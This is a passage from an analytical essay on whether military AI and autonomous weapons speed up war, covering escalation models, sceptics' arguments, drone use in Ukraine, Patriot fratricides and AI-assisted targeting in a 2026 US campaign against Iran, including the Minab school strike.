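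If B keeps people, A does better by removing its own, because being the only fast side is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth only 3. If B removes people, A still does better by removing its own, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to B, so both remove their people and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that a government would rather be the only fast side than have both sides restrained. Some governments may not have that preference. Removing people from the decision also creates dangers. Altmann and Sauer note that machines could attack their own side faster than anyone can intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep a person involved.

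If being the only fast side is worth 2.5 to each government instead of 4, A prefers to keep people if B keeps them, and to remove them if B removes them. If *p* is the probability that B keeps people, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from keeping its own and 2 + 0.5*p* from removing them. Keeping them is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore still remove people, because each is only 60 per cent sure that the other will keep them.

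Work's remarks fit this second game better than the first, since he tied the American choice to what a competitor might do. The difference matters for policy because in the prisoner's dilemma a government would remove people even if it were certain that its rival would keep them, whereas in the second game it would keep them too if it were confident enough that its rival would.

That confidence is hard to establish. Altmann and Sauer observe that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, and that switching from one to the other may only require ticking a box on a screen. A government therefore cannot show its rival that a weapon is still remotely controlled. ECFR expects that once one state adopts autonomous weapons, even reluctant states will feel they must follow.

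The arms build-up can grow in the same way as the exchange of fire. In 1985 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a new deployment might count as destabilising if it was likely to provoke a response that would push the first side to a still higher level. In the model's terms, such a race has *k* above one and a *t* of years. People choose every step and have plenty of time to think.

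Scharre himself doubted that a full arms race was under way. Six years after *Army of None* appeared, he told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that "we are not in an arms race", because the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 per cent of US military spending. Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy has since explicitly described military AI as a race. Spending is also a poor measure of this danger, because an army that already has the drones can remove the approval step while spending almost nothing.

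### Command, escalation and ending a war

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the commander in such a war would be like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but cannot intervene in the play. He thought this was several decades away. Those who expect the faster side to win also want commanders to do their work early, but they assume that good instructions will produce good results. If the flash-war argument is right, good instructions are not enough, because the outcome also depends on rules the enemy wrote. The commander's most important decisions then come before any contact, including how close to send the machines to the enemy's and which other forces to link them to.

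Escalation could turn a crisis into a war that no government chose. The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for a surprise attack, and ground radar showed nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at even but reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

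Petrov could check the alarm because missiles take time to arrive. Altmann and Sauer give 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and hours for bombers, and note that Washington and Moscow had a hotline. If two swarms were a few hundred metres apart, software would have to act on a similar false alarm before a person could look at a second sensor, let alone telephone the other capital.

People can misjudge a situation even when they have time to get it right. *Army of None* also mentions the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, when American officials reported a gun battle with North Vietnamese boats that never took place. Congress authorised the war in Vietnam after that report, and nobody involved was working at machine speed. Delay can prevent a catastrophe, as it did in Petrov's case, but it may not if people do not question the reports they receive.

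Ending the fighting may be harder than avoiding it. As Altmann and Sauer point out, two warring governments have no authority above them that can enforce a halt, as traders in a stock market do. A government may also be unable to recall its own weapons. Fully autonomous weapons are appealing partly because they keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, but without a link they may not receive an order to stop. *Army of None* compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American forces fought after their governments had signed a peace treaty in December 1814, because the news took six weeks to reach them.

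Even with perfect communications, each government may want the fighting to end but have good reason not to stop first. Scharre thinks people will probably still have to suffer and die before wars end. A battle that destroys only machines may therefore use up both governments' weapons without settling their dispute.

### Could designers simply choose restraint?

If clashes grow only when *k* is above one, it seems designers could prevent that growth by setting *k* below one. They could have each system respond with less force than it received, or hold fire until a person has reviewed the situation.

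Machines may be better suited to restraint than soldiers. Altmann and Sauer report that some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine can wait before returning fire because it has no instinct for self-preservation. A government can also lose a machine without having to explain a death. In December 2016 China seized a small American underwater drone in the South China Sea, the United States protested, and China returned it. Several countries have shot down intruding drones without starting a larger conflict. *Army of None* suggests that this may be partly because nobody seriously disputed whose airspace it was, which would not be true over the Senkaku Islands.

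A response rule also need not be a fixed number. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a commander can tell a person to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust that person to work out what that means. He was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that large language models could be trained to be flexible and cautious, and to consider the stakes. If she is right, software could do some of what Petrov did, but it would still have to do so in the time available and against a system whose judgement there was no particular reason to trust.

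The usual reply is that a rival can neither see restraint nor rely on it. A clash dies out only if *a* times *b* is less than one, so A must keep *a* below 1/*b*. If B's replies are 1.3 times as strong as the acts they answer, A's must be less than 0.77 times as strong, and if B's are twice as strong, A's must be less than half as strong. But A does not know *b*. Altmann and Sauer think that no state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and that a state that did could change it back within minutes of the inspection.

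A state may also have good reason to hide its restraint. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre asked what the Sea Hunter, a $20 million American ship that can sail without a crew, should do if an enemy jams its communications and tries to board it. If the navy reveals that the ship will never resist, it invites people to seize the ship. But if the navy keeps the rule secret, or makes it sound harsher than it is, rivals will prepare for a stronger response than the ship would give.

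This reply shows that one side cannot guarantee a calm outcome, but restraint by one side can still help. Against a rival whose *b* is 1.1, lowering *a* from 1.1 to 0.8 turns a clash that grows by 21 per cent a round into one that shrinks by 12 per cent. Such restraint would be enough against a moderately aggressive opponent, even if the two sides never discussed their software.

A more practical rule would separate defence from retaliation. A system could shoot down incoming missiles at once but wait for a person's approval before firing at whoever launched them. This suits a warship with several layers of defence, which can survive the wait, but not drones as close together as those on the ridge, which may have no way to protect themselves except to fire first. How much restraint a side can show therefore depends partly on how far apart the forces are, which governments usually decide before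 any software has to react.

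## The case that people, institutions and physics still set the pace

Both arguments so far assume that automation will make war as a whole faster, which sceptics doubt. They accept that a ship's gun can react faster than its crew, but argue that the war will stay slow if the work between engagements does. People still have to decide what the war is for, work out what the enemy is doing, move troops and ammunition, and repair the software.

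Suppose an air force needs ten hours to strike a target. Finding the target in satellite images takes one hour, and checking it, planning the raid and flying there take the other nine. Software that finds targets instantly would automate much of the air force's observing and orienting, but would save only a tenth of the time.

### Cheap predictions, scarce judgement

The best-known version of this view comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match the four steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth,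 such as whether destroying the tank justifies the danger to people nearby.

Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for good data and judgement. If analysts find 10 possible targets a day and each takes half an hour to review, the reviewers need five hours. If software finds 200, they need 100 hours. A headquarters can then train more reviewers, leave most of the targets alone, or stop reviewing them properly. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces to need more people with good judgement, but an army in a hurry may choose to skip the review.

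They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement can be defined in advance** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgement is difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

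Automatic missile defence at sea has clear criteria and good radar data, which puts it in the top left of the table. A drone swarm ordered to answer any attack has clear instructions but poor data if its only evidence of an attack is a glint of light. Goldfarb and Lindsay class that combination as risky and warn of weapons that react too early to false alarms. Their theory therefore allows for a flash war if an army automates where they advise against it.

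When nobody can define the judgement in advance, more junior people have to make it on the spot. Goldfarb and Lindsay imagine a corporal who must understand local politics and be "a talented hacker", able to reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the fuller, peer-reviewed version of the argument, they expect wars fought with AI to involve "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy".

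*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study that draws on interviews with British defence practitioners and legal experts, lists legal accountability and the role of private companies among the obstacles to using AI in battlefield command.

### Why war suits automation badly

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI has succeeded mainly in business because companies work with stable rules, shared technical standards and millions of similar transactions, which supply data and settle what counts as success. Much of this is missing in war, because each side tries to deceive the other and is often divided over what it wants.

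He takes eight conditions that favour machine learning from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell:

- The task turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs.
- Large sets of examples exist, or someone can create them.
- Goals are clear, and feedback shows whether the system met them.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning that rely on background knowledge or common sense.
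- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some errors are tolerable.
- The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
- The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

Lindsay thinks war makes nearly all of these conditions hard to meet. Tolerance for error is the easiest to meet, since commanders accept that some bombs will miss, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. The condition about slow change is a problem for anyone who expects machine-speed war, because if AI makes fighting change faster, the examples it learned from go out of date sooner.

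Lindsay also revives a 1980s warning from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a largely automated shield against Soviet missiles. Parnas pointed out that its programmers would have to guess what enemy warheads and decoys looked like, and could never test the system under realistic conditions. Armed forces usually get round such problems by fixing software in the field. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would be too short for such fixes.

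Parnas's objection applies to any system that must work the first time. It is a good reason to distrust automated forces that have never fought a real enemy, but armed forces sometimes deploy weapons despite such doubts.

Lindsay doubts that automated weapons will lead to a war that machines conduct. "War 'at machine speed' is just 10 years away, and it always will be," he writes. He accepts that automation of tactical tasks is under way, and mentions armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

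### Longer wars instead of faster ones

An enemy that cannot beat an automated force at its own way of fighting will try another. It might feed the software false data, use tactics missing from the training examples, or attack where the machines are not deployed. Each change forces the automated side to collect new data and reconsider its goals, so Lindsay expects wars to drag on.

Lindsay also gives a political reason why escalation is more likely to be slow and deliberate than sudden. Wars partly test how much each side will suffer for its aims, and a government that sends robots shows little about that. Its enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the war to other regions or prolonging it. A robot army may also be a poor deterrent, since it can kill without showing that its owner is willing to die. Lindsay worries, too, that governments could agree on rules for robots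 in major combat but overlook AI's use in surveillance, repression and conflicts short of war.

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the same journal, *Texas National Security Review*, builds on Lindsay and predicts that wars between machines will be "easier to start, harder to finish". It argues that human suffering influences governments more than lost equipment does, so both sides will keep trying to kill people, and only large numbers of troops will decide the outcome. Like Lindsay's forecast, this prediction rests on theory and history, as neither author had a war between two automated armies to examine.

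### Could software ever command?

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most sweeping claim, arguing in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* that logic limits AI's use in command, tactical as well as strategic, and that more data or computing power will not change this. Their reason is that machine learning generalises from many past cases (induction), while command requires finding the best explanation for a few incomplete clues (abduction).

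In 1983, Stanislav Petrov decided that a missile alarm was false. He had no record of past nuclear attacks to generalise from, but he judged that a satellite fault explained an alarm about only five missiles better than an attack did.

The claim is easier to challenge than Lindsay's, because how a system learns does not settle what it can do afterwards. A language model trained on past text can list several explanations for a strange alarm and pick out the one that seems most likely. Testing whether it chooses well runs into a practical version of the same problem. Real surprise attacks are so rare that an air force could score a model on thousands of invented alarms and still not know how it would handle a real one.

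### The floor under the pace

Physics limits the pace of an exchange even when nobody needs to think. Suppose each side waits to see what a weapon does before answering it. If weapon travel time is *w* and decision time is *d*, the interval between replies is

*w* + *d*.

Software can shorten only *d*, so travel time sets a floor under the interval, the *t* of the earlier escalation model.

The floor disappears if a side answers on warning, meaning it fires as soon as it detects a launch. The interval is then detection time plus decision time, without *w*. For example, intercontinental missiles might fly for 30 minutes, satellites might need a minute to detect a launch, and software might decide in a second. By minute 30, two sides that answer every launch on warning will have fired 29 replies between them, provided they have that many missiles, while two sides that wait for the first missile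 to land will have fired none.

The table uses round, invented figures. In it, software takes one second to decide, and sensors take one second to detect a drone launch or a laser beam and one minute to detect a missile launch.

| Weapon | Time to take effect | Interval if each side waits for the effect | Interval if each side answers on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack with access already prepared | Under 1 second | 1 to 2 seconds | No visible launch to answer |
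| Laser that must burn for 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Attack drone 300 metres away, at 30 metres a second | 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The same drone 10 kilometres away | 5½ minutes | 5½ minutes | 2 seconds |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 minute |

Cyber operations lose almost no time to travel, but an attacker may spend weeks finding a way into a network, and the victim may take months to notice. A rapid exchange is possible only if both sides have already broken into each other's systems and are watching for attacks.

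Lasers also have almost no travel time, but they need a clear line of sight and time to burn through a target. Their main use so far is defence. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk recently shot down its first jet-powered Geran, a Russian attack drone. A laser that destroys a drone does not strike the people who sent it, so they have less to retaliate for than if a missile had hit them.

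For short-range drones, the minimum engagement time depends almost entirely on distance. At 300 metres, a person has no useful time to intervene, whichever rule the two sides follow. At 10 kilometres, a person has several minutes if both sides wait.

Long-range missiles give people the most time to respond, about half an hour, if governments feel safe enough to use it. A country that hides its missiles in submarines can absorb a strike, confirm what happened and still retaliate, but one that keeps them in known silos may fear losing them unless it launches before impact. Even that country gains little by replying within a second, because its missiles escape just as surely if they leave ten minutes before impact, and waiting gives more sensors a chance to expose a false alarm. Long flight times therefore favour restraint between distant, well-protected forces, but help little when forces are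 close together or afraid of being disarmed.

### Fast strikes and a slow front in Ukraine

Ukraine is a good test of the sceptics' argument, because quick drone attacks have coexisted with a front that has moved slowly since late 2022. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister who advocates the technology and wants an "Army of Robots". The figure also does not show how much ground the strikes won.

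Most of these machines have not been autonomous. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without any infantry. But The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that in a similar attack in December 2024, people steered the ground robots remotely. It also summarises a Center for Strategic and International Studies study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The study found no fully autonomous systems in use, meaning ones that find, select and attack targets on their own.

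The researchers did find that single steps had been automated. Small attack drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without that help, so one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. A guidance module costs $50 to $100. The range of target-recognition software has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Zvook, a microphone network, reports an approaching drone to a shared map within 12 seconds. Yet in 2024 Ukraine bought only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of about two million drones it produced, or 0.5 per cent.

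Later reports suggest that autonomy is spreading. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes Nick Brown of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto the military targets they find. On 2 December 2026 Russia hit Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The finding that no fully autonomous weapons are in use may therefore be out of date, although a design's abilities do not show how Russian forces use it.

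The front stays slow partly because destroying a vehicle does not occupy the ground it stood on. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Ukraine is short of soldiers. Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* repeats a CNN estimate that infantry make up at most 10 per cent of most Ukrainian brigades, against a traditional 30 per cent.

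Quick strikes may also be one reason the front moves slowly. Soldiers walking at four kilometres an hour need 45 minutes to cross three kilometres of open ground. A drone ten kilometres away reaches them in five and a half minutes. In the time they take to cross, a defender could send eight drones one after another, checking the result of each before launching the next. When both armies can do this, neither can move many people forward without heavy losses, and faster strikes slow advances further.

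Speed and range can still shape the campaign gradually. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, argues in Teslova's report that the war is "not a stalemate", because Ukrainian drones are pushing Russian supplies farther from the front. If he is right, the effect builds over months as drones damage supply lines, which fits the sceptics' view better than a sudden collapse would.

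Ukraine is weaker evidence against flash war. If people chose the targets for most drones, two autonomous fleets have rarely fought each other there. The governments were also fighting a full-scale war before most of the automation arrived, so no exchange between machines could have started it. Sceptics can cite Ukraine to show that fast engagements do not make the whole war fast, but not to show what would happen if two automated forces met in a crisis between countries still at peace.

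### A long war can turn in minutes

A war's average pace also obscures brief events with lasting consequences. At Midway in June 1942, American dive-bombers set three Japanese aircraft carriers ablaze within minutes. The Pacific war lasted another three years, but Japan never recovered the strength it lost that morning. The bomber crews were following orders and did this without computers, whereas an automated exchange could be just as brief and consequential without anyone having ordered it.

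Suppose two countries have fought over a border province for a year. One night their network defences retaliate against each other, and the exchange spreads to a radar system that one country uses to watch for nuclear missiles. That country's generals lose the radar picture and suspect that the enemy disabled it to prepare for an attack. The war has been slow and will probably be slow again next week, but the generals now have to make its most dangerous decision within the hour.

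Sceptics can answer that the generals are still people, with time to make phone calls and check other sensors. That is a fair reply when the machines have destroyed only things an army can replace, but it is less reassuring when they have destroyed those sensors.

### What newer AI changes

Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new and called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction". Several of his conditions now look less restrictive. Language models can draw on broad background knowledge, work through long problems and explain their answers, although those explanations may not describe how the model reached them. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, processes intercepted Russian messages. Its founder says it does 99 per cent of the transcription work that people used to do, The Decoder reports.

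The shortage of data also eases as a war goes on, because militaries can train their machines on footage from the fighting. Brown says the Hornet's software learned from thousands of hours of footage that Ukraine gathered of Russian equipment during the war. Most of that footage would be much less useful in the first week of a war against a different enemy.

Progress has challenged the sceptics less on tasks where nobody can clearly define success. When Claude searched open-source software for flaws, it had the code, and someone could test whether each flaw was real. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected machines to do well at that kind of task. A commander deciding whether to accept a ceasefire has no such test, because the enemy may be lying about its losses and the commander's own government may be divided over what terms to accept.

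In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts several possible military plans for a commander to compare. He thinks it could speed up operations and reduce staff workload, but still treats human judgement as indispensable. The foreword to US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) likewise states that an advantage in decisions "will not come from replacing military judgment with faster computation".

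Keeping a person in charge may give them less control than it appears to. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) describes how software can determine which information a commander sees, which targets come first and which plans look feasible, before the commander judges anything. It calls human agency in such a system "conditioned" rather than displaced. If software offers three plans and all of them are attacks, a commander who takes a day to choose controls the timing but may never consider waiting.

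Better software cannot shorten a missile's flight, let infantry cross a field faster, or guarantee that an enemy will stop fighting. But the sceptics' argument about judgement only gives governments a reason to keep people in the decision, and does not ensure that they will. A swarm can return fire without understanding the war's purpose, and a government that fears a faster rival may accept poor judgement.

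## Whether commanders keep control of their own fast systems

Expecting the faster side to control a war means assuming that its commanders control their own machines. In Iraq in 2003, American soldiers twice lost control of the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Both incidents happened within two weeks, and the enemy played no part in either.

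### What the Patriot crews saw

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw the symbol for a missile diving towards their position. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew, who had about a minute to decide according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, fired and killed both airmen.

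Much had gone wrong before that minute began. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The crew's training covered generic threats but neglected false alarms and the particular threats in Iraq. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but a crew has little reason to wait when it believes a missile is about to hit its radar.

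On 2 April the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to *Army of None*, a commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning that the crew should prepare to fire. The commander did not know that this order would release the missiles. The system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

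The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. It also criticised the largely automatic way crews operated the system, and noted that the Army had trained them to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

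The automatic approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. To judge how far to trust an alarm, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the sky as well as how accurate the software is.

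### Why people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should raise doubts. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly tested they said the source was, and measured deference by how many participants switched.

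People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people took the advice also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described.

The participants were members of the public looking at a screen, and nobody would die if they were wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained officer would accept a bad target. It does suggest that a short course on a new system could make some users trust it more, which is a concern when an army adopts software quickly.

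### A thousand targets in a day

The largest test of fast targeting so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Much of the targeting ran through the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can pick a target on the screen, and the software proposes a unit to strike it, a weapon and a direction of attack. Klare reports that since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's Claude, which helps to generate and rank target lists. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence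 think tank RUSI, says AI tools in Maven can also estimate civilian harm and assess strikes afterwards. It says the degree of human oversight over these functions in Iran "remains unclear".

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in March that with AI, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said, as quoted by Arab News. The statement does not specify how long those people take or what they check, so it covers an officer who clicks "approve" after five seconds as well as one who spends an hour comparing photographs.

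A headquarters can review many targets at once, so a high strike rate does not by itself prove that review was cursory, though critics often treat it as proof. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that if several people work in parallel. The table shows how many reviewers would have to be working at any moment, day and night, to keep up.

| Time spent on each target | 1,000 targets a day | 342 targets a day (the 38-day average) |
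|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 7 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 15 |
| 5 hours | 209 | 72 |

Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which is a small staff for a military headquarters. If a lawyer, an imagery analyst and an intelligence officer each needed ten minutes per target, the total would triple to 63, which is still manageable. Even an hour per target would take about 125 people. The rate therefore allows careful review, though it doesn't show that any took place.

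The pace also slowed. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. If strikes and targets are roughly equivalent in these counts, the average fell from 1,000 on the first day to about 450 a day over the next ten, and then to fewer than 300. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, they had about three times as long per target in April as on the first day.

A better measure is how many targets the staff had prepared before the war. Air bases and headquarters do not move, and armed forces keep files on them for years. If 900 of the first day's targets had already passed a full review, officers had only 100 new ones to examine, and one person spending ten minutes on each would finish in about 17 hours. The United States also chose the day the war began. Unlike the Patriot crew, its planners had no missile coming at them and could have spent another week reviewing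 the fixed targets, at some risk of losing surprise.

Moving targets, such as people, differ from fixed ones, such as schools. Thomas Withington, a RUSI researcher quoted by Harding, says AI greatly speeds up tracking a person through phone signals, and that the chance to strike that person may be brief. *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) repeats a claim that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, took 11 minutes and 23 seconds from finding the target to completion. That figure comes from a single research centre and needs confirmation.

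### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). A United Nations mission counted 157 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Klare reports more than 170.

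The Pentagon began an inquiry in March and has been slow to publish it. In October, officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections in November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The fullest account of its findings is a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on officials who would not give their names. They described a series of failures that built on one another:

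- The site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that builders had walled it off by 2017. An image from 2018 shows play markings on the ground.
- An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main database.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, which shortened the time for finalising targets.
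- Staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
- Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.
- Hegseth had cut most of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.

Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and for spotting its deficiencies, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In March, officials had told the New York Times that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. The later account does not contradict them. People left the record out of date, and AI played a role because others trusted the software to catch the mistake. This is an unusual form of automation bias, since they seem to have relied on a check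 that Maven was not performing.

A role for AI is therefore well reported but not officially established. Arab News noted in September that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. Even if the officials' account is right, staff working without Maven might also have missed the school. In 1999, long before such software existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad location data. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but a human relying on a false record would not have protected the school.

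More reviewers would not necessarily have helped either. Three people who each independently catch half of all errors will together miss only one in eight, but if they all read the same outdated entry, they may all miss the same error. A source outside the main database, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019, could have saved the school.

The staff cuts may matter more than the software. Reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. Centcom's old team of ten could have done this in about two working days, while its one remaining member would have needed four weeks. The officials did not know whether such a review would have raised questions about Minab. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes, and a headquarters could have spent the time saved looking at new images of each site. Palantir has since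 added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with that work said the feature has already caught some anomalies. Some staff had assumed Maven already made this check, and its addition suggests that software can speed up the questioning of targets as well as their approval.

### Control of the strikes and control of the war

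American commanders controlled the rate of their own strikes. They raised it to 1,000 a day, let it fall and stopped in April. They had more control than the Patriot crews did, which supports the first view, but only for one side's campaign. The same war also tests the larger claim that the faster side can dictate how a war goes and when it ends.

Planners chose first-day targets that they thought would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Iran still fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes an unpublished Army report that calls the opening attacks on US bases the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. American and allied forces intercepted most of these attacks, but on 1 March an undetected drone killed six American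 soldiers at a command post in Kuwait.

Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. It did not need to decide faster than Centcom to do this, because shipowners will avoid a strait if they think they might well lose a tanker there, whether attacks come every minute or every other day.

The bombing stopped through an agreement that Pakistan mediated. Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April, shortly before President Trump's deadline. Iran had rejected a 15-point American proposal and offered ten points of its own, which Trump called a workable basis for negotiation. Both governments claimed victory, but talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States then blockaded Iran's ports.

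A second agreement in June declared a permanent halt to the fighting, provided for the strait to reopen, waived oil sanctions on Iran and left 60 days to negotiate the rest (Irish Examiner, *US-Iran deal takeaways*, 2026). A government that could dictate terms would hardly have needed to waive sanctions. Two weeks later, the United States accused Iran of sending drones against two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha a few days after that (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over, but he also said the talks would go on (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

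The war was still unsettled in December. Iran insisted that the strait would stay closed until Washington met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, while the American blockade had turned back 163 ships. At least 19 vessels came under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, or about one every 34 hours. Iran was sustaining the conflict at less than a thousandth of the rate of American strikes in February, when the United States was hitting a target every 86 seconds.

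The United States could speed the war up and reduce its own part in it, but it did not end the war without Iran's agreement, so the conflict does not count as steered under the three questions set out at the start of this reference. It was not runaway either, because leaders had days or weeks between most of their decisions and used that time to set deadlines, send envoys and change their minds.

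Trump disputes this reading. He said in December that the United States "could end it very quickly" and that it had not used major force. If that were true, the war would be under American control. But striking more than 13,000 targets in 38 days had not ended the war, and neither had the death of Iran's supreme leader on the first day. John Allen hoped speed would bring about "moral collapse", but even an opening blow this severe did not produce it.

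A better reply from defenders of speed is that the aims were unusually ambitious. House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) lists regime change and the destruction of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes among them. A slower campaign might have achieved less and let Iran fire more missiles. The war shows that a large lead in speed over a weaker opponent was not enough to settle it, but not that speed was useless. It also provides little evidence about a war between two equally fast sides, since Iran was never close to matching the American rate.

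### The Midnight Hammer comparison

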